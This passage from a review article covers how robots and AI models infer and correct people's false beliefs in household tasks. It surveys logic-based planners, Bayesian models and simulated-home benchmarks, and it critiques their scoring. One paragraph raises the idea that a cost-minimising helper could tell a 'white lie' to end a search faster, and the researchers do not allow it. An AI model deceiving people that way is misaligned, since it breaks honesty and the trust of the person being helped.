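4. A returns, moves the cube to box 2 and leaves again.

Dissing and Bolander worked out a story on paper and then acted it out in front of the robot Pepper. In the story, a cube is in box 2, and A and B both believe it is there. But A never saw B move it, so A thinks B still believes it is in box 1, and B thinks the same about A. Pepper answered questions about this correctly, although it had not been programmed for the task. The system breaks the story into ten actions, which could have produced 1,024 copies of the starting world, but only four worlds remained at the end.

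A helper that tracked only first-order beliefs would detect no problem here, since nobody is mistaken about the cube. It couldn't predict that A might go looking for B to pass on news that B doesn't need. The demonstration doesn't show whether this happens often enough in a home to justify the extra reasoning.

Dissing and Bolander prove that their system will pass any false-belief task in which people only come and go and move cubes in and out of boxes, as long as the robot notices every action. That condition was hard to meet, even with tags on the cubes and two extra cameras. Someone had to repeat an action in most of the 25 runs with people, usually because a cube had moved too fast for the cameras.

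Pepper uses two simple rules, rather than a planner, to decide how to help based on what a person believes. The first applies when a person says which cube they have come for. Pepper tells them where it is unless they already believe it is there. This rule is meant for false beliefs, but as written it also covers people who have no idea where the cube is. The second rule applies when a person reaches for a box. Pepper checks whether they wrongly believe anything is inside and, if so, tells them where it is now, beginning with "If you are looking for".

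Opening with "if" lets the robot help without inferring the person's goal. With Alice at the left cupboard, it could say, "If you are looking for the tea, it is now on the right," without knowing whether she wants tea or coffee. This works less well when many items have moved. If Bob had cleared out a whole shelf, Alice would have to listen to the new location of everything on it.

The system can announce a correction, but it can't represent how the correction changes Alice's beliefs. In the standard version of this logic, a truthful announcement deletes the worlds in which it is false. In Alice's only remaining world, the tea is on the left. When she hears that it is on the right, the announcement deletes that world and leaves her with no coherent beliefs. Dissing and Bolander suggest a richer model that ranks worlds by plausibility, so that Alice can fall back on the next most plausible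 one. RP-MEP avoids the problem because its messages overwrite the old belief.

### False beliefs that the robot causes

Dissing and Bolander's robot watches people move things. A robot that does housework will also move things itself, often when nobody is looking, and so it will cause false beliefs in people. The salted pasta water was one example. Favier and colleagues built a planner that looks for such problems before the robot starts work.

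The planner distinguishes facts that anyone in the kitchen can see, such as the stove being on, from facts that a person knows only if she was there when they happened or has been told, such as the water being salted. It uses this distinction to update the person's beliefs at every step of a possible plan. Because the robot doesn't control her, the plan has one branch in which she salts the water before fetching the pasta and another in which she fetches the pasta first. If she salts the water first, the robot doesn't need to say anything. It can clean the counter while she is away, which leaves her with a false belief about the counter but doesn't affect her cooking.

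If she leaves first, the salt does matter, and the planner looks for the fewest facts the robot can tell her so that no remaining false belief would change what she does next. It tries one fact, then two, and so on. It also finds the action that caused the false belief and tries a plan in which the robot waits until she returns to add the salt.

Favier and colleagues tested the planner on 1,536 problems about cooking pasta, packing boxes and servicing a car. In seven-eighths of them, the person started with at least one false belief. Their previous planner solved 7.1% of that group, and the new one solved every problem. The comparison favors the new planner, because the old one can handle false beliefs only if someone writes special rules for each task, and nobody had written any for this test.

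At least 87.5% of the problems involved a false belief, but only 72.6% of the plans included a message, so the planner does leave harmless false beliefs uncorrected. When the planner could also delay actions, the share of plans with a message fell to 68.1%. The drop is small partly because delaying an action can't prevent a false belief the person had from the start. The researchers also kept a delay only if the person would not have to wait for the robot.

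These figures don't show whether the messages were worth the interruption. The planner treats every message as instant and equally burdensome, and it corrects any false belief that would change the person's next action. It also assumes that the robot is always right and that the person either knows the truth or has a false belief, so it doesn't cover Bob's guest, who has no belief about the tea.

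The planner also doesn't account for what people learn from seeing that an object is missing. If someone wrongly believes that the pasta is in the kitchen, standing in the kitchen and seeing no pasta doesn't change her modelled belief. The planner treats this as another false belief to correct, so the robot could tell a person looking at an empty shelf that the pasta isn't there.

### Working backwards from what people do

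All three systems estimate what Alice believes from what she saw or heard. If Bob texts her about the swap, their estimate will still be that she doesn't know, whatever she does next. Bayesian models can revise that estimate based on which door she opens.

Many of these systems build on the model in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017), which is also the source of the food-truck puzzle. In one version, a student leaves his office and sees a Korean truck. He walks past it and round the corner, finds a Lebanese truck, and turns back to the Korean one. Most people conclude that he wanted Mexican food and thought the Mexican truck was parked round the corner, although no Mexican truck appears in the scene.

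The model reaches this answer by assuming that a person sees whatever is in their line of sight, updates their beliefs sensibly, and then acts to get what they want without walking further than they need to. It runs that process in reverse with Bayes' rule. For a single action, the formula is

Pr(beliefs, desires, percept, situation | action) ∝ Pr(action | new belief, desires) × Pr(new belief | percept, old belief) × Pr(percept | situation) × Pr(old belief, desires, situation).

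The last term is what the observer assumed before the person moved. The other three represent planning, belief updating and seeing. The model evaluates these terms for every combination of beliefs and desires, and the combinations that make the action likely become more probable. The tea calculation with q was a small version of this, with two possible beliefs and two possible desires for Alice.

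In place of that calculation's fixed 90%, Baker and colleagues use a more flexible rule, in which the chance of an action is proportional to

exp(β × the action's expected value),

where β measures how reliably people choose the better option. They set β at 2.5 to fit people's judgments in the food-truck experiment. At that setting, someone choosing between two actions picks the better one 90% of the time if it is better by about 0.88 units, on a scale that also counts the cost of walking. When the options are nearly equal, the choice is close to a coin toss, so it reveals little about what the person wants. This makes sense for a helper. Alice's choice of cupboard would mean less if she had only been deciding which of two equally good teas to drink.

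Baker and colleagues' model can also infer facts about the world that the observer can't see. In their second experiment, the observer doesn't know where three food carts are but watches someone who can see them. If the person looks at a cart and walks away, it probably wasn't their favourite, or it was closed. Similarly, a robot that missed what Bob did but saw Alice look into a cupboard and leave empty-handed could infer that what she wanted probably wasn't there.

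This approach requires a lot of computation. The second experiment has only 24 possible worlds, and the model evaluates all of them. But ten objects in five cupboards can be arranged in 5^10 ways, or nearly 9.8 million, not counting the possibilities for what Alice believes or wants. Baker and colleagues note that evaluating every combination could be impractical in more complex settings, and suggest alternating between guesses about beliefs and guesses about desires.

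### Putting the Bayesian model on a robot

In 2023, Hellou and colleagues adapted this model to the toy-swapping game. They simulated 500 runs. In each run, a searcher visited the boxes eight times, sometimes after missing a swap and sometimes after watching one. They varied how often the searcher had a false belief and how often the searcher wanted the toy, then compared those rates with the model's estimates.

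The belief estimates followed the true rates closely, and so did the estimates of what the searcher wanted when the searcher was standing at a box. Across all positions in the room, the model underestimated the searcher's interest, putting it at 40% or less when the true figure was 50%. This is a problem for a robot meant to help early, because it has to act while Alice is still crossing the kitchen.

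Matching the rates is also a weak test. If the searcher has a false belief half the time, a robot that tossed a coin would report the right rate but be wrong on half the visits. The runs in which the searcher always or never had a false belief are stronger evidence, because the robot can match those rates only by being right every time.

The simulated searcher goes to the box where they believe the toy is if they want it, and to the other box if they don't. A robot that knows what the searcher believes can therefore easily infer from their choice of box whether they want the toy. Real people who don't want the toy may go to either box, or sit down.

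In *Where is My Favourite Toy?*, Hellou, Vinanzi and Cangelosi (2024) gave the robot a harder problem, with two toys and several rooms. One simulated person puts a skateboard in a storeroom and goes for a walk. While he is out, another person takes the skateboard to play with and leaves a ball in its place. When the first person returns, the robot has to work out which toy he wants from where he goes.

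The original model did not include toys moving unexpectedly, so Hellou and colleagues added a factor to the belief update that gives more weight to surprising changes. They tried various values and settled on 8. For example, if the odds that a toy has moved are 1 to 99, the factor raises them to 8 to 99, or about 7%. The value 8 does not come from psychology, and a different household might need a different one.

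In three scripted stories, the model's estimates mostly matched the beliefs and preferences that the researchers had written down as correct. Some of its mistakes arose because it revises its estimate for each moment using later events as well as earlier ones. In one story, it dated the person's belief that the ball was in the first storeroom one step too early, because it already had data from the next step, in which he went there and found it. A robot helping someone in real time doesn't have data from the next step, so these results probably overstate how well the model would perform there.

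The simulated robot also acts on its estimates. It tells the first person that the skateboard is in use, asks the second to swap it for the ball, and delivers both toys. The scenario specifies that the second person agrees to the swap. In a real home, the robot would also have to work out whose turn it was, even if it could tell who wanted the skateboard.

### Deciding what to say and when

In the models so far, the robot either speaks whenever a false belief matters or follows a script. Buehler and Weisswange instead weigh the value of each possible message against the drawbacks of sending it. Like Baker and colleagues, they use a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which describes someone choosing actions step by step with incomplete information. They model the person with one POMDP and the helper with another, in which the missing information is what the person believes.

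The helper predicts what would follow from each possible message and from saying nothing. A message changes the person's belief, which changes her next action. That action changes the scene, and what she then sees changes her belief again. The helper adds up the expected penalties and chooses the option with the lowest total. In one example, a message carries the same penalty as one and a half of the person's moves.

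Buehler and Weisswange's helper can also consider that Alice is only 60% sure, or has no idea, whereas the tea calculation allowed only for her being certain, rightly or wrongly. The helper stores a probability for each degree of confidence she might have and updates these probabilities whenever she moves. It therefore treats ignorance and false belief as two ends of one scale.

In one demonstration, a simulated walker moves through a small maze. She knows where she is going but isn't sure where she is, and she wrongly believes that a door on the short route is open. The helper does not know at first what she believes about the door or her destination. The walker turns right, looks around, and turns right again, towards the door. The second turn makes most sense if she knows her destination and thinks the door is open, so the helper tells her that it is closed. A simpler system that only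 detected her leaving the best route could also have warned her, but she would not have known which of her beliefs was wrong.

Examples like this show that the method can choose sensibly when to speak and what to say, but not how often it does. Buehler and Weisswange worked through only a few hand-built situations, and the walker followed the same rules of behaviour that the helper used to predict her. The helper also looks only two steps ahead and then relies on estimates for a walker who has no uncertainty left, so it may undervalue a warning about a mistake whose consequences come later.

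Buehler and Weisswange mention that a helper that minimises costs could tell a "white lie" if a false message had the same good effect as a true one and cost less. For instance, if Alice were about to start a long search for tea, telling her that there was none left would end it quickly. They don't allow the helper to lie, because this could damage the person's trust and is ethically controversial. In RP-MEP, the actions rule out lying. The robot can tell Alice that the bowl is in cabinet 2 only if it believes so, though it may be wrong.

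### What each approach needs in advance

People have to write most of this knowledge by hand, so Rabinowitz and colleagues tried to have a neural network learn it instead. *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) introduced this network, ToMnet, which stores what it learns about agents in general in its trained weights. After observing a particular agent, it also produces a short numerical summary of that agent's character and current state. Rabinowitz and colleagues found that the network learned to predict the behaviour of agents with false beliefs without being taught about beliefs, and that they could also train it to report those beliefs directly.

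ToMnet is now mainly of historical interest for robot helpers because it cannot choose how to help, and it isn't clear that it learned the right thing from its millions of examples. A study in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) rebuilt the network and found that it predicted paths accurately, including in a Sally-Anne test. But about a tenth of its training data was false-belief scenarios, and the study concluded that the network was mostly recognising patterns it had already seen.

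| Approach | What it needs in advance | How it estimates beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Shvo and colleagues | Every action, its effects and who would notice it; a list of possible goals; everyone's starting beliefs | From what the person could notice or has heard |
| Dissing and Bolander | The kinds of action people can take and who sees them | From what the person saw |
| Favier and colleagues | The shared task, the ways a person might do it, which facts are visible, and everyone's starting beliefs | From what the person saw or has heard |
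| Baker and colleagues | A map, the possible worlds, beliefs and desires with starting probabilities, and the cost of moving | From what the person saw and did |
| Hellou and colleagues | The same, plus a hand-set weight for unexpected changes | From what the person saw and did |
| Buehler and Weisswange | A map, possible destinations, how well the person sees, and the cost of a message | From what the person saw, did and has heard |
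| *Machine Theory of Mind* | A very large number of recorded paths | From patterns in past behaviour |

In Alice's kitchen, the choice of method depends mostly on how sure the robot can be about what she saw. If it watched the door the whole time and knows that she missed the swap, a logic-based planner will find the right help quickly and can explain how it did so. But none of the three logic-based systems can use a one-in-five chance that she saw the swap. They have to treat it as a yes or a no, and the wrong choice leads to the coffee. The Bayesian models can represent that uncertainty, but have done so only in small worlds with a few objects.

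All the hand-built systems also need someone to anticipate what Alice might be doing. Pepper had soup on its list of goals, and inferred that she was making it because it fitted better than coffee. If she had picked up the can to take to a neighbour, Pepper would still have inferred that she was making soup and told her where to find a bowl.

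## Tests of AI helpers in simulated homes

Vision-language models have learned from huge amounts of text and images what people tend to do in kitchens, so unlike Pepper, they don't need a list of possible goals. Since late 2025, researchers have tested whether these models can use that knowledge to help simulated people who have missed something. Models released before mid-2026 mostly failed. Newer ones do much better on a similar test, but reasoning about what other people know is still one of their weakest skills.

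### Answering and helping

In most tests of machine theory of mind, a model reads a story and then answers a question about what a character believes. A question such as "Where does Alice think the tea is?" already identifies whose beliefs matter, which object in the kitchen is relevant, and when to think about it. A household robot has to work these out itself, and then do something useful before Alice finds the tea on her own.

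Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, point out two more differences. A helper has to come up with possible goals itself instead of choosing from a list of answers, and it has to keep revising them as the person moves. Committing to a goal too late leaves little to help with, while committing too early may waste time on the wrong one.

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same tasks to measure whether AI agents can answer questions about beliefs, which it calls "literal" theory of mind, and whether they can act on beliefs, which it calls "functional" theory of mind. Two or more agents share a simulated house, but each is barred from some rooms, has a few facts that the others lack, and can send only a few messages. In one task, the first agent knows which kitchen cabinet a picture frame belongs on but isn't allowed into the kitchen. It spends 15 turns on other jobs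 before telling anyone. By then a second agent has guessed at a cabinet, a third has put the frame on it, and the task is nearly over.

The researchers accepted a task only if the agents could finish it when every agent had all the facts, so failures should come from poor sharing of information and not from clumsy movement. After each run, the researchers asked the agents what the others knew. On the hard half of the tasks, none of the seven models finished any task in all three attempts, yet on average they answered 45.0% of these questions correctly.

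Those two numbers aren't comparable, since the first requires three successes in a row and the second is an average over single attempts. These are the averages over single attempts for both:

| | Tasks finished | Belief questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tasks | 18.7% | 19.1% |
| Hard tasks | 5.2% | 45.0% |

The gap between answering questions and finishing tasks does not appear on the standard tasks, where Gemini-Pro even did better at finishing tasks (39.2%) than at answering questions (27.5%). The gap on the hard tasks comes partly from how the researchers made them. An AI agent wrote new tasks using old ones as examples, and for the hard set, 90% of the examples were tasks that leading models had failed to finish. Nobody selected for difficult belief questions, and the models did better on the questions than on the tasks.

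Better evidence comes from 40 failures that Juneja and colleagues read through. They traced 37 to problems such as withholding a fact that a partner needed, sending a scarce message to the wrong agent, or asking a partner to work in a room it couldn't enter. So models sometimes fail to use what they can report. But the partners mostly lacked information rather than having false beliefs, and none were people.

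### MindPower

*MindPower* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) puts the model in the position of a household robot in 590 scenarios, built in two home simulators. In 390 of them, someone has a false belief, usually about where an object is. In the other 200, someone has a goal they haven't stated. For example, a man in a wheelchair keeps moving back and forth because something is blocking his way.

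In a typical false-belief scenario, Alice puts an apple on the kitchen table and leaves. David puts it in the refrigerator. Alice comes back and walks around. The model watches the whole video and then writes out six steps:

1. Perception: what happened in the video.
2. Belief: Alice thinks the apple is on the table, but it is in the refrigerator.
3. Desire: the robot wants to help Alice get the apple.
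4. Intention: to take the apple out and hand it to her.
5. Decision: to correct her false belief by giving her the apple.
6. Action: walk to the fridge, open it, pick up the apple, walk to Alice.

The researchers call the second step "second-order", but it is first-order belief attribution.

GPT-4o produced 2.91% of the actions in the reference answers when it wrote out all six steps, and 0.82% when it skipped to the last two. The test used 118 scenarios, a fifth of the total, so the gain is small enough that two or three perfect answers would account for it. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning scored 0.90%, but its prompt contains no worked examples, while the other two prompts contain two each.

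Nine people who watched the same videos scored 26.26%, nine times GPT-4o's score. This is still strangely low, since most adults who watch Alice search the kitchen for an apple could surely help her. The score is probably low because each answer is compared with a single reference list of actions.

One score, action correctness, is the share of reference actions that appear in the answer. The other has the misleading name "success rate" and is

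(2R₁ + 3R₂ + 5R_L) / 10,

where R₁ measures the overlap in single actions, R₂ the overlap in pairs of neighbouring actions, and R_L the longest sequence of actions that both lists contain in the same order. If each action counts as one unit, three ways of responding to Alice would score as follows:

| What the robot does | Action correctness | "Success rate" |
|---|---|---|
| Brings her the apple, exactly as in the reference | 100% | 100% |
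| Brings her milk from the refrigerator | 75% | 62.5% |
| Walks over and tells her where the apple is | 25% | about 20% |

The robot that brings milk scores well because it gets three of the four actions right. The robot that tells Alice where the apple is scores lowest of the three robots, even though it solves her problem.

This also makes it hard to interpret the 15.40% that the researchers' own model scored on action correctness after training on the other 472 scenarios. The model may have learned either to help people or to write lists the way the annotators liked to. But some of the low scores reflect real failures. Several models scored zero because they mostly wrote steps such as "identify" and "scan", which the simulated robot can't carry out.

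The scores for reasoning are no more reliable. When GPT-4o graded the answers for consistency and helpfulness, it gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 8.72 out of 10 and the people 8.19, even though Gemini's action correctness was only 1.35%. GPT-4o evidently gives high scores to fluent accounts of what Alice believes, whether or not the right actions follow.

The false-belief scenarios have the same loophole as the toy-swapping game. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a model can misread the start of a scene and still choose the right action, as long as it finds where the object ended up. A robot that always fetched whatever had moved last would therefore do well without tracking anyone's beliefs. Two of the three prompts for writing the stories include an example in which Mark moves some perfume to the living room and then searches the bathroom. He moved it himself, so he can't think it is still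 in the bathroom, and a robot that tracked his beliefs would conclude that he was looking for something else. Annotators removed implausible stories afterwards and may have caught any like this.

### Watching, and mostly keeping quiet

A model given the whole video is shown that Alice ends up searching. *MindHelper*, by Zhang, Wan and colleagues, builds on the same scenarios but shows the model only what has happened so far. The model decides at each moment whether to act. If it acts, the simulator carries out the action and the model observes the result. As in the example of David's apple, the robot should stay silent until a false belief actually hinders the person.

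The researchers watched recordings of the runs to see whether the robot had completed each task, which is a much better measure than word overlap. They also counted how often the robot acted within the allowed time when someone needed help, and how often it stayed silent when nobody did. The first row below is a switched-off robot, added for comparison. The last column shows timely interventions minus needless ones.

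| | Tasks completed | Acted in time when needed | Silent when not needed | Average of the two | Timely minus needless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched off | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.25% | 0% | 86.61% | 43.31% | −13.39 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.80% | 10.59% | 99.51% | 55.05% | 10.10 |
| MindClaw | 14.36% | 35.71% | 99.90% | 67.81% | 35.61 |

GPT-5.4 scored 99.51% for silence, but a robot that never did anything would score 100%. GPT-5.4's average of 55.05% is only five points above what that robot would get, and Gemini's average is below what the robot would get. Zhang, Wan and colleagues recognised this problem and measured how often each model stayed silent for an entire episode, including episodes where someone needed help. A video model called OneThinker did so every time and Qwen3-VL-8B did so 98.86% of the time, so neither had learned when to keep quiet.

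The silence scores may also be too high for another reason. The researchers define them as the share of episodes in which the robot stays silent throughout. But Qwen3-VL-8B's score of 99.96% would require more than 2,000 episodes, and *MindPower* has 590 scenarios, so the researchers may have counted individual moments instead. Judging by its token use, GPT-5.4 made about 37 decisions per episode. If it had a 0.49% chance of interrupting needlessly at each one, it would do so at least once in about 17% of episodes, rather than 0.49%, though that would still be tolerable in a home.

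A fairer score must count both missed chances and needless interruptions. In *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) use F1, which is high only if a system catches most of the right moments to step in and seldom steps in at the wrong ones. When they gave systems a general role and let them decide when to speak, one called Dispider made only 0.05 needless remarks per minute of video, but its F1 was 1.09%.

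### MindClaw's table of beliefs

Zhang, Wan and colleagues built MindClaw, in the last row of the table, for their own test. Their abstract gives its rate of timely intervention as 36.63%, but their results table gives 35.71%. The results table's figure is the one to use because only it produces the average of 67.81% printed beside it.

Like a map-based tracker, MindClaw records both facts and people's beliefs. In Alice's kitchen, it would store the fact that the tea is in the right cupboard and Alice's belief that it is in the left one. At each moment, a component called the Trigger chooses whether to record a fact, record a belief, reason about whether a belief is hindering someone, plan an action, or do nothing. Rules drawn from earlier successes and failures settle the clear cases, and a language model decides the rest.

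MindClaw completed no tasks after the researchers removed its table, and it failed to start planning in 76% of the cases that called for action. MindClaw therefore depends on its table, but this is weaker evidence that every helper needs one, because the researchers had designed MindClaw's other parts to read from the table and GPT-5.4 completed 3.80% of tasks without one. The result also shows that the average score is a weak measure, since it fell only from 67.81% to 61.39% and stayed above GPT-5.4's even though MindClaw no longer completed any tasks.

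Removing the rules cut task completion to 3.06%. The most common mistake was that the Trigger did nothing when it should have recorded a belief, which happened in about 61% of such cases. Without that record, MindClaw had nothing to reason about later when the person got stuck.

Even the full system failed at 86% of tasks, and a likely reason is that it has to get several steps right in a row. With GPT-5.5 choosing, the Trigger picked the correct operation 64% of the time, not counting moments when the correct choice was to do nothing. To help with a moved apple, it has to record where the apple was, record what the person believes, update the apple's location, reason about the problem and plan an action. If each step has a 64% chance of being right, the chance of getting all five right is

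0.64⁵ ≈ 0.11.

This estimate is rough because errors at different steps are probably related, but it is close to the 14% of tasks that MindClaw completed.

The table also stores only one location per object and person, so MindClaw can't record that Alice probably missed the swap but may have seen it through the doorway.

### People who follow a script, and warnings that come too soon

The people in these scenarios follow stories written in advance. They never ignore the robot, misunderstand it or get annoyed with it, and they don't learn to rely on it. Some newer simulations are less rigid. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) uses a language model to simulate whether a person would put back something the robot moved, go along with the change or skip the planned step. For example, a simulated person might leave a laptop on the sofa because moving it again isn't worth the effort. A robot's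 bad guess can therefore have consequences, although the simulated reactions may not match those of real people.

*MindHelper*'s rule about waiting is more debatable. It prevents a robot from scoring well by announcing everything that has moved. But it also penalises a robot that tells David about the apple while he is still walking towards the wrong place, even though many people would prefer to be told then. By the earlier calculation, the robot should speak at once if there is more than a one-in-five chance that Alice is about to waste a minute. *MindHelper* would count speaking before she was stuck as a mistake. If the jar contained drain cleaner, a robot that followed the rule would wait too long.

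Yang and colleagues do allow for early warnings. When they prepared training videos, they looked for signs that something was about to go wrong, so the right moment to speak could come before any harm. They then ran 60 cases with Reachy Mini, a small robot, 20 of which called for a warning about an error or risk. None of these cases tests false beliefs, but they do show how well recent models judge timing:

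| | Average timing error in warning cases | Completion score in warning cases (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 21.39 seconds | 0.326 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.08 seconds | 0.712 |
| Gemini 3 | 1.62 seconds | 0.827 |
| ProAgent | 1.26 seconds | 0.893 |

In ProAgent, the researchers' own system, a small model watches continuously and decides only when to step in, while a larger one works out what to say or do. This matters because large models can be slow. In the researchers' video tests, GPT-6, Gemini and Claude took 15 to 20 seconds on average to produce their first words, compared with about one second for ProAgent. If Alice faced a 60-second search, a helper that slow would not speak until at least a quarter of the search was over.

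### Measuring the time saved

A simpler way to score a helper is to measure how much faster people finish with it than without it. This credits any help that saves time, and a switched-off robot scores zero. Zhang, Lu and colleagues used this measure to evaluate MindZero, a method for training a model to infer what someone is trying to do.

It is hard to train a model to read minds because nobody can supply the correct answers. MindZero gets around this by having the model list several possible goals, with a probability for each, and rewarding it when those goals would explain what the person did. If qᵢ is the probability that the model gives to goal i, the reward is

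Σ qᵢ [log P(actions | goal i) + log P(goal i)] − Σ qᵢ log qᵢ.

The first part is high when the model gives more probability to plausible goals that make the person's actions likely, and the second is high when it spreads its probability over several goals.

Alice at the left cupboard shows why both parts are necessary. When the robot thought there was a one-in-five chance that she had seen the swap, the correct chance that she wanted tea was 0.74. Three possible answers would earn these rewards:

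| Model's stated chance of tea | Reward | Reward without the second part |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | −0.99 | −0.99 |
| 0.74 | −0.69 | −1.27 |
| 0.50 | −0.82 | −1.52 |

With the full formula, the best answer is the correct probability. Without the second part, the best answer is to claim certainty.

In a simulated home, where the person might be setting the table or loading the dishwasher, a small model trained this way sped up the task by 19.1%, compared with 2.3% without the training. GPT-5.2 reached 9.4% and Gemini-3-Flash 17.7%. Removing the second part of the reward reduced the trained model's speedup to 5.2%, and letting it name only one goal at a time reduced it to 10.3%. These results are some of the best evidence that a helper should take its uncertainty into account when it acts, as the seventh ability on the earlier list requires.

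Twelve people also took the place of the simulated person. They worked 19.7% faster with MindZero and 23.4% faster with Gemini-3-Flash, a difference that could easily be chance with so few people (p = 0.24). These tasks test whether the helper can infer a goal, not whether it can correct a false belief.

*ProToM* (Bortoletto, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that watches two agents with separate goals and can suggest that one do something for the other, such as pass a tomato. The program estimates how many steps each possible message would save, averaged over the agents' possible goals. It sends a message only if the saving is large enough and the agent probably wouldn't have done the same thing anyway. This is close to the earlier rule for speaking, but adds the second condition.

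ProToM, which sends advice to agents, was tested in a grid-based cooking game with separate rooms, where agents see only the room they are in. A third of the 21 situations required no advice. With ProToM, both simulated agents reached their goals every time, in less than half the time they took without advice. ProToM sent an average of 0.81 messages per game.

Nine pairs of people then played the game. With ProToM they always succeeded, in a little over half the time they took with no adviser. With advice from GPT-4o, they succeeded 66% of the time and took about 39% longer than with no adviser. GPT-4o sent only slightly more messages than ProToM (1.50 per game against 1.27), so the problem was mainly the content and timing of its messages. Bortoletto and colleagues chose GPT-4o, already an old model at the time, because the stronger o3 needed 49 seconds per step.

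ProToM could see every room and chose from a short list of messages that were all possible to carry out, advantages that no household robot has. So the tests could not include a case where Alice is right and the robot is wrong.

### What newer models can do

Newer models have since replaced the ones that scored low in *MindPower* and *MindHelper*. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these newer models in November 2026. Each model controls a robot through simulated weeks in a household, where the robot can talk, search, carry things and operate devices. The test has 750 scored episodes covering 15 social skills. In one episode, a young child asks for some juice that is really wine, and the robot has to both refuse and move the cup out of the child's reach.

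Claude Fable 5.2 passed 82.0% of the episodes and GPT-6 Astra 83.5%. GPT-4o, the model in the main *MindPower* comparison, passed 24.3%.

Kim and colleagues also had another model judge whether the robot tried to do something appropriate, whether or not it succeeded. Averaged over all the episodes, GPT-4o tried to do so 53% of the time, more than twice as often as it passed. It often wrote a sensible reply as plain text without using the command that makes the robot speak, so the residents heard nothing. GPT-6 Astra tried to act appropriately 89% of the time and passed 83.5% of the time. The gap between choosing a good response and carrying it out has shrunk from about 29 percentage points to 6, at least across social skills in general.

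Theory of mind ranked 14th of 15 skills, with a pass rate of 66.1% across the best models from six developers. Memory for people's habits and preferences ranked fourth, at 87.4%. So a model may remember that Bob moved the tea while Alice was out and still not work out that Alice doesn't know. Individual models' pass rates on theory of mind ranged from 26.7% to 86.7%. If the researchers divided the episodes evenly among the skills, each model faced only 30 on theory of mind, so the best passed 26 and the worst 8.

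The 4% in *MindHelper* and the scores above 80% in *LUDIUS* are not directly comparable, because *LUDIUS* gives models much more support. It supplies speakers' names, retrieves relevant memories and organises the robot's commands into convenient tools. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 46.2% of the household episodes with a minimal set-up and 79.5% with the full one. Some of the models that failed in *MindHelper* might have done better with similar help.

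The theory-of-mind episodes also give the robot more of a prompt. In one example, someone throws away a rotten apple while its owner is out, and the robot has to explain that it is gone when the owner later asks the robot to fetch it. In another, a resident who has taken the afternoon off asks whether a housemate thinks the resident is still at work. The robot has to keep track of who knows what in both examples, but the person starts the conversation and names the subject. In an example closer to Alice's problem, someone mistakes a housemate's new umbrella for their own and picks it up, and the robot has to point out the mistake. Kim and colleagues do not report separate scores for these kinds of episode, so their results don't show how often a current model would speak up to help Alice if she silently opened the left cupboard.

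## Experiments with people and robots

Unlike a simulated resident, a real one can dismiss a correction. Alice might hear that the tea has moved, decide that the robot is confused, and open the left cupboard anyway. Or she might take the advice, get her tea sooner and still find the robot irritating. Experiments with people therefore need to measure whether the help makes a task faster or reduces mistakes, whether it corrects the false belief, and whether people think better of the robot afterwards. Few experiments measure more than one of these, and the results don't always agree.

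### Fewer mistakes in a sushi kitchen

The best evidence that well-chosen information improves people's performance comes from a sushi-making task run by Buehler and colleagues. Fourteen people each worked with a robot arm to fill customer orders in a kitchen displayed on a large screen, pressing physical buttons to cut, cook, shape and stack ingredients. Each order took about 15 actions. Participants had to remember six recipes, several ingredients looked alike, and each order showed only the finished sushi.

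Some false beliefs came from misremembering a recipe. A person who thought it called for the other kind of shellfish might pick that one up, cut it and add it to the board before noticing the mistake. Other false beliefs came from losing track of the robot, which might have started on a different order or fetched the same ingredient. These are closer to Alice's problem, because something changed while the person was paying attention to something else. The robot's messages could show the correct recipe or highlight a place on the screen.

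Each person did one trial with messages and one without, in random order. Across all trials, people made 587 errors in 8,515 recorded actions, and the researchers attributed 481 of the errors to something the person was wrong about or had missed.

People also improved a lot with practice, so the researchers compared how much each person improved from the first trial to the second. Suppose practice removes 8 errors and messages remove 5. Someone who gets messages only in the second trial will improve by 13 errors, and someone who gets them only in the first by 3. The difference is twice the effect of the messages. In the experiment, people who had messages second improved more (p = 0.014), and some who had them first got worse when the messages stopped.

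The correlation between getting messages second and improving was 0.64, which is large. But with only 14 people, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.17 to 0.87, so the true correlation could be anywhere from small to very large.

Messages also shortened the runs of errors that a single false belief can cause. But many runs were short even without messages, and in those cases interrupting the person would have helped little.

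The first author secretly chose these messages, following the program's principles and using the same information, in what researchers call a Wizard of Oz study. The program itself was too slow, needing about 8 seconds to plan each step while people acted about every 2 seconds. Slowing people down to 8 seconds per action gave them time to think, and they made fewer errors, which defeated the purpose of the test.

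Buehler and colleagues later ran the program on the recordings. For 74% of the messages the human sent, the program would have sent a similar one at about the same time. It would also have sent more messages overall. The live result therefore shows what a trained person can achieve by thinking about a partner's beliefs. The program might have done somewhat worse or annoyed people more.

The live trials also compared the program only with sending no messages, so they can't show that tracking beliefs was what helped. A printed recipe card might have prevented many of the same errors. In a separate test, the researchers did compare their program with two simpler helpers, one that suggests the next few actions after a mistake and one that points out every false belief, even irrelevant ones. Their program caught more errors at the same rate of needless interruptions. But this test again replayed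 old recordings, and the researchers assumed that one message about a false belief would end the whole run of errors. In the live trials, some long runs continued despite the messages, and some participants said they had trouble understanding the messages.

### Correcting people who are sure of themselves

The sushi makers could check a highlighted location at a glance, but a correction is harder to accept when the person cannot see the evidence.

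The earlier toy-swapping work contains no data on this. Hellou and colleagues followed their 2023 simulation with a demonstration in which two actors played the game in front of the robot Pepper. When the searcher had missed the swap and came back to the first box, Pepper directed the searcher to the toy. When the searcher had watched the swap, Pepper said that the searcher was no longer interested in the toy. Many of the toddlers gave more help than this, opening the empty box for an adult who had watched the swap. The 2024 study by Hellou and colleagues took place entirely in simulation.

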